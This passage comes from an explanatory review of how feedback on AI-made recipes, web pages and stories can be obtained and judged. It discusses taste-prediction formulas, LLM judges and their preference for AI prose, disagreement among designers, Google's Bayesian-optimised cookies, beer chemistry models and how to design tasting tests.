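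Tagkopoulos, Sfondilis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization*, measured how far a simple sum goes wrong. The most obvious way to predict the saltiness of a soup is to average the saltiness of its ingredients by weight:

T = v₁T₁ + v₂T₂ + … + vₙTₙ

Each v is an ingredient's share of the total weight, and each T is the strength of its taste from 0 to 100. Tagkopoulos and colleagues used a slightly stricter version of this sum, which engineers developed to estimate the stiffness of composite materials and which gives an upper and a lower limit. They applied it to 70 foods that a trained panel in the Netherlands had rated for five tastes.

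| Taste | Foods that tasted stronger than the upper limit |
|---|---|
| Salty | 97% |
| Sweet | 93% |
| Umami | 90% |
| Sour | 80% |
| Bitter | 26% |
| All five together | 77% |

The method predicted a saltiness of 2.8 for pea soup, but the panel rated it 44. Bitterness looks like an exception only because hardly any of the foods were bitter.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to cooking. As a soup boils, water evaporates and the salt stays behind. Browning creates new sweet and savoury substances, and heat releases glutamate, the main source of umami, from proteins. Some ingredients also strengthen each other's taste. Compounds in meat and mushrooms can make glutamate taste up to eight times as strong.

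Cooking probably explains only part of the error. Some of it comes from assuming that taste rises in proportion to weight. If pure salt scores 100, the formula gives a gram of salt in 99 grams of water a score of only 1, but that water would taste distinctly salty without any cooking.

The researchers then added corrections based on the ingredient list, such as the shares of water, salt, sugar and protein, and fitted them to the panel's ratings. The average error, excluding bitterness, fell from 14.7 points to 7.3. An ingredient list therefore contains more information about the cooked food than a simple average captures, at least for a model that has learned from foods people have tasted. But the researchers had to estimate many of the quantities, and they haven't tested the corrections on foods from another database. Three of the four researchers have ties to PIPA, a food AI company.

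A language model doesn't have to rely on averages, because it may have read that soup gets saltier as it boils down. It still can't tell from a list of ingredients how long somebody boiled the soup. Predicting how strong a taste will be is only part of the task, since people may not want their soup that salty.

### Scoring culinary choices with a fixed map

*FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) tests models' culinary decisions without tasters or a model as judge. Each of its 534 tasks offers eight ingredients and asks for three, for example to replace Boursin cheese or to go with a particular vegetable. A program called Epicure had already scored all 56 possible sets of three from 0 to 100. It represents relationships among 1,790 ingredients as distances on a kind of map. A model's score is the number Epicure gave to its choice.

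Among 27 models, Grok 4.6 scored highest with 65.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0, but the differences among the leading models were too small to identify a winner. Command R+ scored lowest with 47.9. It chose fromage blanc, quail eggs and goose eggs to replace Boursin, which earned 15 points. Choosing at random would score about 31 on average across all the tasks.

Scoring with a fixed map avoids a model's possible bias toward its own writing style, and it gives the same choice the same score every time. But the scores depend on the quality of the map. Three public versions of Epicure gave the top score to the same set as the original in only 28% to 38% of tasks, although they ranked the 27 models in a similar order. Some evidence suggests that the maps reflect what cooks do. When recipe commenters had swapped one ingredient for another, the public versions ranked the substitute they used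 above roughly 80% of the alternatives in the same food group.

Chen and Hayretci also trained a small model on 270 of Epicure's best answers. On new tasks, it scored 13 points higher than a copy trained only on the answer format. They interpret the gain as the model learning Epicure's preferences, not as evidence of better taste. Nobody cooked any of the combinations, so the scores are external but not grounded feedback.

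### Models' own recipes

Most of these studies use foods or recipes that already exist. A company had developed and sold every product in TasteBench, and people had presumably cooked most of the Food.com recipes before rating them, so both datasets probably contain few complete failures. A model's own drafts might include some obvious failures, which would be easy to reject, but also combinations nobody has written about, which might be harder to judge. Accuracy on existing products could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model would judge its own recipes.

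Researchers who compare generated recipes with each other often only read them. In *Losses that Cook* (2026), a home cook, a pastry chef and a baker read pairs of recipes written by two versions of a model, looking for errors and choosing the more plausible recipe.

No published study appears to have compared a language model's ranking of its own recipes with the results of a blind tasting. *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers* (Tac, Gardner and Kuhl, 2026) probably comes closest, though its system isn't a language model. The system was trained on 2,216 burger recipes and gradually turns random noise into a list of ingredients and weights. The researchers generated a million burgers, removed those too similar to existing recipes, and chose the one that appeared most often. They did this twice, requiring greater novelty the second time.

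This method is a form of self-assessment because it treats the recipes the system is most likely to produce as the most delicious. A chef worked out how to cook the burgers, and 101 people tasted them blind in a restaurant. On a scale from 1 to 7, both burgers scored 5.8 for flavour, compared with 5.4 for a Big Mac. Two other burgers, which the researchers had selected first for low environmental impact or good nutrition, scored 5.0 and 4.0.

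These results are consistent with the idea that the burgers the system produces most often taste good, but they don't test it properly. The two winning burgers contained beef, while the two that did worse were based on mushrooms and beans, so people may have preferred beef. The Big Mac also came from a shop, while chefs made the other burgers for the event. A better test would include beef burgers that the system rarely produced, prepared with the same care. If people liked those just as much, how often the system produced a burger would not predict how good it tasted.

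In a follow-up study, *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) served six new meatless burgers to another 101 people. Overall liking ranged from 3.1 for a savoury oat burger to 5.3 for a mushroom burger, so an accurate ranking would have been useful, but they don't report how the system would have ranked the six. The chef had also adjusted the quantities, and Tac and Kuhl say the ratings reflect the work of the chef and the system together.

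They did predict each burger's average liking, with average errors of about half a point or less even for burgers from the earlier tasting. However, these predictions used what the tasters reported, such as a strange aftertaste or a tough patty. Texture is especially hard to predict from ingredients and weights, which don't show how finely the chef chopped the mushrooms or how firmly the patty held together. Tac, Koosis and Kuhl (2026) found in *Texture Independently Drives Liking in AI-Generated Alternative Protein Burgers* that texture affected how much people liked the burgers separately from flavour.

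## Judging design and writing

A model can read a whole story it has written and look at a screenshot of a web page built from its code. It can therefore examine the finished work, whereas it can't taste a burger made from its recipe. But it doesn't use the page to get something done or get bored halfway through the story.

### Looking at the page

Code for a web page is a set of instructions, like a recipe, and mistakes in it can be hard to spot until a browser draws the page. Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, built a loop that shows a model the result:

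1. A model writes the code for a page that a user has requested.
2. A browser draws the page, and a program takes a screenshot.
3. A model that can process images compares the screenshot with the request and lists faults in layout, contrast, spacing and so on. It doesn't see the code.
4. A second critic turns those comments into specific changes to the code.
5. The first model rewrites the page, and the loop starts again.

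A model judge scores each version from 1 to 10 on four qualities, and the system keeps the version with the highest average.

Only the second step adds external feedback. The screenshot might show a button covering a line of text, which is a fact about the page that the model may not have expected when it wrote the code. This feedback is grounded, like the result of a code test. But the model's judgment of whether the page looks good is still an opinion, and it is self-assessment if the same model wrote the page.

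In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the pages for 600 requests and acted as both critics. The average score rose from 7.58 to 8.05 after three rounds. Sansford and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, to 8.40, from keeping the highest-scoring version of each page. But scores vary by chance, so picking the highest-scoring of four versions would raise the average somewhat even if the pages never improved.

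The critiques seem to help. A weaker model's score rose by 6.2% after one round with Claude's visual critique, but by only 1.5% when it revised its code without any critique. In that test, however, the critic was a stronger outside model. Sansford and colleagues don't report the same comparison for Claude's own pages, so it is unclear how much Claude gained from looking at them and how much from trying again.

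The judge was checked against human votes on 200 pairs of pages from WebDev Arena, a site where users vote between pages written by two models. It gave the users' favourite the higher score in 69.5% of pairs and the lower score in 22%, with ties in the rest. But nobody asked people whether they preferred the revised pages to the first drafts, so some of the improvement could come from the judge and the critic favouring the same features.

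The loop also influenced the model's designs. Because the critic saw only one screenshot, the model was instructed to avoid pop-ups and keep everything visible at once. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that operates the page before the critique and compares the results with a demonstration of how the page should behave. This comparison shows whether a menu opens when clicked, but how sensible the menu's placement is remains a matter of opinion.

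### Faults that a screenshot doesn't show

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with software experts on 654 pairs of web pages. A judge could choose either page or call a tie. GPT-4.1, the best model, matched the experts' verdict 70.3% of the time, while people doing the same task matched it 84.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 still scored 69.6% when given only the code, but 60.6% when given only the screenshots. It was judging the pages mostly by their code, though newer models may make better use of images.

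Reading the code isn't a reliable way to find out whether a page works. In a separate test with 502 checks of specific functions, about 28% of the functions GPT-4.1 approved from the code did not work. For a model that could click through the pages, the figure was 18%, but that model failed to confirm 30% of the functions that did work, sometimes because it couldn't find its way around the page.

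Models can be good at finding the faults that usability experts look for. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model found 73% and 77% of the usability problems in two apps, while five experts together found 57% and 63%. But models also report problems that don't exist. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025) found that these made up 24.3% of the problems GPT-4o reported. GPT-4o found more problems with visual simplicity than the experts did, but it did worse on flexibility and user control, such as whether users can undo a mistake. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and Luchs (2025) had GPT-4o review 30 websites three times each. It was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how serious it was, which makes it harder for a designer to decide what to fix first.

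Specialized training can improve a model's answers about screenshots. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.5% on 2,000 questions about the usability of app screens, while a much smaller model trained for the task scored 79.6%. However, screenshot questions can't test what happens after the user touches the screen.

*Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from an app for making quizzes. OpenAI's o1 approved of a form because its important fields were visible, so users had less to remember. A human expert noticed that the text describing a field disappeared as soon as the user started to fill it in.

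A model could miss a similar fault in a bakery's order page. Suppose its first draft has pale grey text on white and a button that overlaps the price. The model identifies both faults in a screenshot and fixes them. The second draft has three tidy fields with a hint inside each and one large button, and the model rates it 9 out of 10. A customer then opens the page on her phone and taps the date field. The hint that orders need three days' notice disappears before she reads it, so she enters tomorrow's date and presses the button. An error message appears at the top of the page, out of view, so she assumes the order has gone through, and her cookies never arrive.

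The screenshot was accurate, and the model was right that the page looked tidy. Even a test that filled in the form might have missed the problem, because a model that has seen the code knows about the three days and would probably enter a valid date. Watching one real customer place an order could have revealed it.

### When designers disagree

Almost everyone would agree that a button shouldn't cover the price, but designers agree much less about which of two working screens is better. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared the same 600 pairs of mobile screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, two designers chose the same screen only 62.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins, media players and cameras (54–57%).

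Peng and colleagues asked 13 of the designers to explain their choices on the pairs that had caused the most disagreement. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. Some thought dark colours looked premium, while others found light ones more trustworthy. These designers often noticed the same features but valued them differently, so looking more carefully wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

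GPT-5 predicted an individual designer's choice 57.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.7%. Those figures look poor, but no judge that gives everyone the same answer could get close to 100%. Suppose the designers split 75 to 25 on every pair. Two of them chosen at random would agree

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time, almost exactly the real figure. A judge that always sided with the majority would then match an individual designer 75% of the time. If some pairs divide the designers more than others, as they did here, the ceiling is lower still.

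A judge can get past this ceiling only by learning whose taste it is predicting. Peng and colleagues trained a small model on 360 of one designer's choices, and it correctly predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time. The same model reached 57.5% when trained on all 20 designers' choices, which was twenty times as much data. The difference is small, but it suggests that adding more people's opinions doesn't make up for not knowing whose opinion the model is predicting.

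Researchers can raise agreement between experts by asking narrower questions. In Li and colleagues' study, two experts gave the same verdict on only 65% of page pairs, counting ties, but agreement rose to about 90% when they used a list of yes-or-no checks for each request. These checks mostly establish whether a page does what the user asked, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the experts shared the same taste. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides aesthetic quality into twelve indicators, and also tests whether a model can locate the flawed part of a design.

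### Choosing between stories

A language model can read stories directly, without a screenshot. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. They chose 2,480 pairs in which one story had clearly more votes despite being posted later. They also balanced the pairs so that a judge couldn't do well just by preferring longer stories.

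Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten off-the-shelf models, picked the Reddit story with more votes from a pair 73% of the time. Small open models scored between 56% and 66%. A model with only 8 billion parameters reached 78% after training on 43,827 other pairs. When the researchers trained judges to explain their reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%. Votes are an imperfect measure of quality, because people also vote for social reasons, and Reddit's users are more likely to be male and educated than the general public.

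People had written all of those stories. Judging stories written by models, which is closer to self-assessment, was much harder. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, and the trained judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared the two, they chose the story the judge had ranked best 57% of the time and the one it had ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. These pairs came from opposite ends of the trained judge's ranking, so two ordinary drafts would probably be even harder to tell apart.

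In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five collections of comparisons into the 4,729-pair Writing Quality Benchmark. Experts had judged four of the collections, and members of the public had judged the fifth. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained a judge on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. The table gives pairwise accuracy for this judge, two OpenAI models and Pangram, an AI-text detector.

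| Texts compared | Whose verdict | GPT-4o | o3 | AI detector | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI writing | Experts | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Long pieces, human and AI | Experts | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Two pieces of human writing | Experts | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| AI answers | Public | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
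| Average | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

The trained judge has the best average, but part of its lead may come from recognising AI prose. On the first set of pairs, a program that only estimates whether a machine wrote the text got every answer right. When people had written both texts, the trained judge did no better than o3. Its accuracy on the public's verdicts was also close to chance, so training on professional writers' edits didn't help it predict popular taste.

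The trained judge was still useful for choosing between drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had models write 100 first drafts and 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random revision and the revision the judge scored highest, without knowing which was which. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so most of the improvement came from the judge's choice rather than from revision alone. This is good evidence that filtering can work for prose when the judge has learned from experts, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote the drafts could have chosen equally well. *EnGRICH* (2026) has since trained judges on people's written critiques and tested them on LitBench and the public part of the Writing Quality Benchmark.

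### Polished and familiar prose

GPT-4o's 7.5% in the first row means that when experts preferred the human text, GPT-4o preferred the AI text more than nine times out of ten. In an example from the same paper, a model compared its own writing with a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux about a humiliating restaurant dinner. It preferred its own version, praising it as tighter and smoother.

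*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found a similar preference in a judge that had written none of the stories. In the study, 115 people rated 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. They gave the two groups similar ratings. For creativity, the AI stories averaged 3.27 and the human stories 3.16. The judge, an older open model called Llama 3.3, gave every AI story a 5 for creativity and five other qualities.

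Llama's scores for the human stories varied more but had little relation to people's ratings, with correlations of 0.31 for detail, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even a very good judge might not have matched them closely. Nearly all the raters were also native Italian speakers, who could read the human stories in machine translation. Still, unreliable ratings can't easily explain why Llama scored human and AI stories so differently when people rated them almost the same.

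Llama also tended to give higher scores to stories whose words it could predict more easily, even when the question was about originality. This held across the whole collection but not among the AI stories alone, where the scores hardly varied. AI prose is usually both polished and predictable, so these results don't show which of the two qualities raised the scores. People also slightly preferred predictable stories. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) cites research in which readers preferred AI poems to human ones because the AI poems were more straightforward.

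### Whose taste counts

The public likes easy prose more than expert writers do. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. They gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and 131 members of the public then compared the human passages with the models', without knowing which were AI-written. Writers, who judged each other's work, preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while the public preferred it in only 44%.

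The two groups gave different reasons. Members of the public often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The experts wrote more about imagery, rhythm and the narrator's point of view, and criticised passages that explained too much.

The experts' preference for human writing reversed when Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The experts then preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs, and the public did in 69%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that the training removed the clichés and ornate language that had put the experts off. One of the writers later worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

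Experts also agreed with each other much more than members of the public did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.41 to 0.67 for writing quality and the public scored 0.07 to 0.22. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take this as a reason to use experts for such judgements. But people trained in similar programmes may agree because they learned the same standards, which aren't necessarily right for every reader. A literary magazine has good reason to follow the experts, while a company writing the instructions on a packet of cookie mix should probably listen to people who want something easy to follow. A model asked only which text is better has to guess which group's standards to apply.

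A single score also doesn't show which qualities have changed. When Sansford and colleagues' weaker model revised its web pages three times, its overall score rose from 5.24 to 5.69, but its code-quality score fell from 4.92 to 4.76. Their judge also agreed with users less often when it gave one overall mark (48.5%) than when it scored four qualities separately (69.5%), mainly because single marks produced more ties. In writing, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared scores from a judge from Chakrabarty and colleagues with human labels for "slop", or low-quality AI text. The correlation was only 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for another collection.

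Designers usually discuss a screen, sketch on it or edit it, and rarely give it marks. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) reports that forms for rating or comparing screens often fail to capture what designers want. For writing, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses separate marks for creativity, style and emotional resonance from professional evaluators who had eight hours of training. It keeps only pairs where at least two of three evaluators agreed, which makes the reference judgments more reliable but leaves out the most divisive pieces.

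An average can hide that division too. If half the readers rate a story 9 and the other half rate it 1, it averages 5, the same as a story everyone finds mediocre. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore groups items by how much people agreed about them, and compares how well the judge and one person from the panel each agree with the rest of the panel. On software tasks, including summaries of code and the notes programmers write to describe their changes, the best judges from earlier studies agreed with the rest of the panel less than that person did overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

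## What useful outside feedback requires

A developer can get outside feedback on a model's recipe from several sources. The table orders five of them by how close they come to the outcome, using a chocolate chip cookie as the example.

| Source of feedback | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another reader's opinion | Missing steps, odd proportions, a prediction based on earlier batches | How this recipe turns out |
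| Simulation or formal check | Whether the recipe meets a stated rule, such as a limit on sugar | Everything the rule or simulation doesn't cover |
| Instrument | How hard, moist or acidic the baked cookie is | Whether people like it |
| People tasting the cookie | How much they like it on that occasion | Whether they will want it again |
| Behaviour over time | Whether they keep buying it | Whether the taste, the price or habit brings them back |

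Feedback further down the table usually costs more and takes longer, but it isn't always more useful. A baker who wants to know why a cookie crumbles may learn more from measuring its moisture than from a year of sales figures.

If a formal proof checker accepts every step of a mathematical proof, the theorem holds as stated, and the proof needs no further review by mathematicians. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

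No program can do this for a cookie, though simulations can test part of a recipe. Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, built 24 tasks in which a program scores a plant-based recipe by how closely eight of its nutrients match those of an animal product. Researchers can then compare design methods without cooking anything. But a recipe could match cheddar on all eight nutrients and still taste bad.

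### What readers miss in an untested idea

A reader's opinion of a research idea can leave out a lot. In Si and colleagues' study, AI ideas lost their lead over human ones once researchers had tried them out. To find out why, they sorted the reviewers' comments by topic. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and said little about how anyone would test it. Afterwards, nearly all of them discussed the results. One gave a low score to a method for making models more empathetic because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

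The researchers could also have changed the ideas while carrying them out, but their changes, about three per idea, were all to details of the experiments. In six of the AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One early reviewer had thought a planned study with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a later reviewer complained that the finished project had no human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the scores of the AI ideas still fell much more than those of the human ideas.

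Before the experiment was run, a more careful reader might have caught some of the weaknesses that later reviewers found, such as a method that would need a lot of computing power. It is harder to predict whether a method will beat a simple prompt, and the experiment tests this directly.

### Google's cookies

Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, describe how Google employees baked and tasted 144 versions of a chocolate chip cookie. A program called Vizier suggested the recipes using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. It works as follows:

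1. People decide what can vary and by how much. The Google team took its first ranges from recipes on the internet, such as 150 to 500 grams of sugar for 167 grams of flour.
2. They bake a few recipes scattered across those ranges, and tasters rate them.
3. The program fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the ratings. For any recipe that nobody has baked, the model gives a predicted rating and a margin of uncertainty. Similar recipes get similar predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the recipes people have tasted.
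4. The program chooses the recipe with the largest expected improvement.
5. People bake and rate that recipe, and the program updates its model and goes back to step 3.

The expected improvement of a recipe x is

EI(x) = average of max(0, f(x) − b)

where b is the best rating so far and f(x) stands for the ratings that x might get, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. Suppose the best rating so far is 1.0. Recipe A is close to the current favourite, and the model predicts 1.1 for it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Recipe B is quite different, with a prediction of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.11 for A and 0.31 for B. The program therefore suggests B, although A has the higher prediction, because B has a fair chance of being much better.

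This program also predicts how good an untested recipe will be, much as a language model predicts quality when it rates its own work. But the program bases its predictions on tasters' ratings of similar recipes and updates them after every tasting. Sutton complained that language models don't update their predictions this way.

In Google's Pittsburgh office, volunteers tasted 90 cookie recipes, usually a dozen per tasting. They first ate a control cookie, then rated the others against it. On most days the scale ran from −3 to 3, with 0 for a cookie as tasty as the control. About 31 people returned forms at each tasting, and each rated about ten recipes.

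Bakeries at Google's headquarters in California made about 1,000 cookies from each of the other 54 recipes, and cafés served them as a lunchtime dessert. A control cookie was impractical there, so people rated the cookie from 1 to 7 on a tablet near the exit. They submitted only about seven ratings for every 100 cookies served, but a typical recipe still received 56. The highest-rated recipe averaged 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent".

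The California chefs could veto or edit Vizier's suggestions to protect their customers. When they edited a recipe, the team replaced the original in Vizier's database with the new version, so the program learned from the cookie people had eaten. The chefs made most of their edits early and later became more willing to bake unusual suggestions.

To check whether the optimisation had worked, Kochanski and colleagues compared Vizier's predicted best recipe with random recipes from the same ranges. The predicted best was 0.9 to 2.9 standard deviations higher, depending on the round. But both sides of the comparison were Vizier's predictions, and the paper reports no tasting of the predicted best recipes. A final blind tasting against the control would have been stronger evidence.

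### Two offices, two cookies

The results differed between the two sites. The table gives the recipe Vizier predicted would be best at each site and the one people rated highest, along with the original Toll House recipe, the first published for chocolate chip cookies. All quantities are for 167 grams of flour.

| Recipe | Sugar | Cayenne pepper | Chocolate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, predicted best | 262 g | ¼ tsp | 186 g dark |
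| Pittsburgh, highest rated | 108 g | ¼ tsp | 196 g dark |
| California, predicted best | 90 g | almost none | 259 g dark |
| California, highest rated | 127 g | ⅛ tsp | 245 g milk |
| Toll House | 315 g | none | 230 g semi-sweet |

The claim of "much less sugar in California" in the paper's summary is true only of the predicted recipes. California's highest-rated cookie had slightly more sugar than Pittsburgh's. The difference in cayenne is more consistent, since both California recipes contained at most half as much as the Pittsburgh ones.

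Even that difference may have little to do with the cities. The California bakeries refrigerated their dough overnight, and people ate the cookies about two hours after baking, compared with less than one hour in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh tasters had also come to take part in an experiment with colleagues, while the Californians were choosing a dessert at lunch, so the Pittsburgh tasters may have been more open to a pinch of hot pepper. The ratings therefore reflect particular people in a particular setting, and a company that wants to sell cookies in supermarkets would need to ask its own customers.

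Feedback from one group can also mislead when developers reuse it for another. Vizier started the California round with what it had learned in Pittsburgh, and Kochanski and colleagues later concluded that this may have helped less than they had hoped because preferences differed between the sites. Tasters also disagreed within a site. Many in Pittsburgh liked the cayenne but others didn't, so the researchers regard optimising a single average score as a limitation of their design.

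### Whether an instrument can replace the tasters

The bakers scooped more than 100,000 cookies for this experiment. An instrument that could rate a cookie would save most of that work, and instruments are also much more consistent than people.

Szymańska and Hughes (2024), in *Robotic Optimization of Powdered Beverages Leveraging Computer Vision and Bayesian Optimization*, replaced tasters with a camera. Their robot made cappuccinos from powder, and the camera measured how much of the foam's surface was covered by visible bubbles, since fine foam looks and feels better. Four cups made with identical settings varied by only 0.8%. Over 50 cups, Bayesian optimisation adjusted the mixing time, mixing speed and pouring height until bubbles covered about 11% of the surface, slightly less than when a person made the coffee.

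The measurements also revealed a conflict, because cups with fewer bubbles tended to have shallower foam. The cameras could measure both qualities precisely, but they couldn't show which one a drinker would prefer.

#### Texture machines

A texture machine presses a sample of food twice, imitating a bite, and records the force. Tac and colleagues used one on the six burgers from their blind tasting with 101 people. Hardness ranged from 0.33 to 23.67 newtons, but neither hardness nor stiffness was significantly related to any word the tasters chose to describe texture. Resilience, which measures how readily the patty springs back, was closely related to whether people called a burger tough (a correlation of 0.96) or mushy (−0.94).

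The machine may therefore have been useful, but nobody could have known without asking people which of its readings mattered. Even the result for resilience is uncertain, because comparing six measurements with 15 descriptions gives 90 correlations, and four or five of them would look significant by chance. Tac and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory because they tested only six burgers.

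#### Electronic tongues and noses

An electronic tongue is a set of sensors that each respond to several substances in a liquid. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Tea Quality Evaluation*, a 2026 review, explains that the combined pattern of responses serves as a chemical fingerprint of the liquid's taste. Electronic noses work in the same way. In *Integrating E-nose, E-tongue, and HS-SPME-GC–MS analysis reveals the volatile profile*, an electronic tongue completely separated six samples of wampee, an Asian fruit. This result shows that the samples differed, but not which ones people would prefer to eat.

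*Research Progress on Intelligent Prediction, Debittering Technologies, and Multi-Dimensional Evaluation*, another 2026 review, states that electronic tongues don't measure liking. It recommends using them to rank many samples by bitterness and choose a few for people to taste. Electronic tongues can rank bitterness because researchers calibrate their readings against human ratings.

#### Predicting smell from molecules

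Other researchers try to predict smell from chemistry, without a physical sensor. Early models used a molecule's measured properties to predict how strong and how pleasant people would find its smell, as *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) recounts. A later model, the Principal Odor Map, learns to predict the words people use for a molecule's smell from its structure. *GraphNOSE* (2026) still describes the problem as open. Molecules with similar structures can smell quite different, and a single molecule's smell can change with its concentration.

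Food contains mixtures, in which one substance can suppress the smell of another (*olBlend*, 2026). The method in *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) estimated how similar people would find the smells of 112 real mixtures, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with human judgements. A company could use such a model to imitate a known aroma with cheaper ingredients. But similarity to an existing smell doesn't show whether people would enjoy a new one.

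#### Better beer from chemical measurements

The best case for instruments comes from Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*. They measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers, collected 180,000 reviews of them from the website RateBeer, and had a trained panel of 16 people taste every beer. They then trained statistical models to predict how much people liked each beer from its chemistry alone.

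On beers left out of training, the best type of model explained 67% of the variation in the online reviewers' scores, but only 9% of the variation in the panel's. Noise is probably part of the reason, since the online scores averaged out individual quirks over a mean of 720 reviews per beer. The two groups also liked different beers. Their scores correlated at only 0.29, and the online reviewers, mostly enthusiasts, gave low marks to lagers and non-alcoholic beers. More expensive beers tended to get higher scores, but the correlation was much weaker for the panel (0.19) than online (0.49).

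Schreurs and colleagues then used the model to try to improve a poorly rated blond beer. They added a mixture of substances that the model had linked to high scores, such as ethyl acetate and lactic acid. Trained tasters preferred the new version in blind comparisons, and the same approach worked for a non-alcoholic beer. This is good evidence that the links were real, because the tasters were not the people whose ratings the model had learned from. But the tests compared the new beers only with the originals, so they don't show that the model's mixture was better than one an experienced brewer would have chosen.

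Instruments can therefore stand in for tasters to some extent when the product is familiar. Once a model has learned from enough ratings, it can use chemical measurements to predict how a particular group will rate another beer of the same general kind. But all those ratings came from people, and confirming the result still required people to taste the improved beers.

### Designing a useful test

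The beer study also shows why it matters who gives the feedback. A brewery that used RateBeer scores to improve a lager would be following the tastes of people who mostly don't care for lager. *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers* instead covers a single segment of lager drinkers.

A test should hide from raters anything the developer doesn't want to measure. The link between price and online scores suggests that drinkers may rate a beer more highly if they know it is expensive. The test should also hide who wrote a recipe, since people may rate a cookie differently if they know a computer designed it.

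A control cookie separates the effect of the recipe from the effect of the day. If everyone is hungry, the control will score well along with the other cookies. The control has to differ from the test cookies only in recipe. Google's first control was Chips Ahoy, a packaged brand, so a test cookie could have beaten it just by being fresh. The team later baked a control alongside the test cookies. Tasters still knew which cookie was the control, and a blind design would have prevented that from influencing them.

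The number of raters depends on how much they disagree. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of s, the average of n ratings has a standard error of

s / √n

If s is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the standard error is 0.67 with five tasters and 0.27 with 31. If a separate group tasted each cookie, a company would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points between two cookies at the usual 5% significance level. It would usually need fewer if everyone tasted both, because a harsh marker would mark both down. Bayesian optimisation also reduces the number needed, because it uses each recipe's ratings to help estimate the scores of similar recipes.

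More ratings of the same few items can't replace more items. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews of the finished projects separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on four of five measures. None of the differences was significant when they counted each of the 43 projects once.

Picking the recipe with the highest score creates a further problem, because that recipe was probably also lucky. If 30 equally good recipes each got one noisy score, the highest would on average be too high by about two standard deviations of the noise, compared with about 1.5 for the highest of ten. This affects the plant-based yogurt project, where an algorithm came much closer to the target than a food scientist. Thomas and colleagues report that a panel of five people rated each recipe once, and that the algorithm had 30 recipes to choose from while the scientist had ten. They accept that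 this exaggerates the algorithm's lead. A second tasting of both winners would correct for it.

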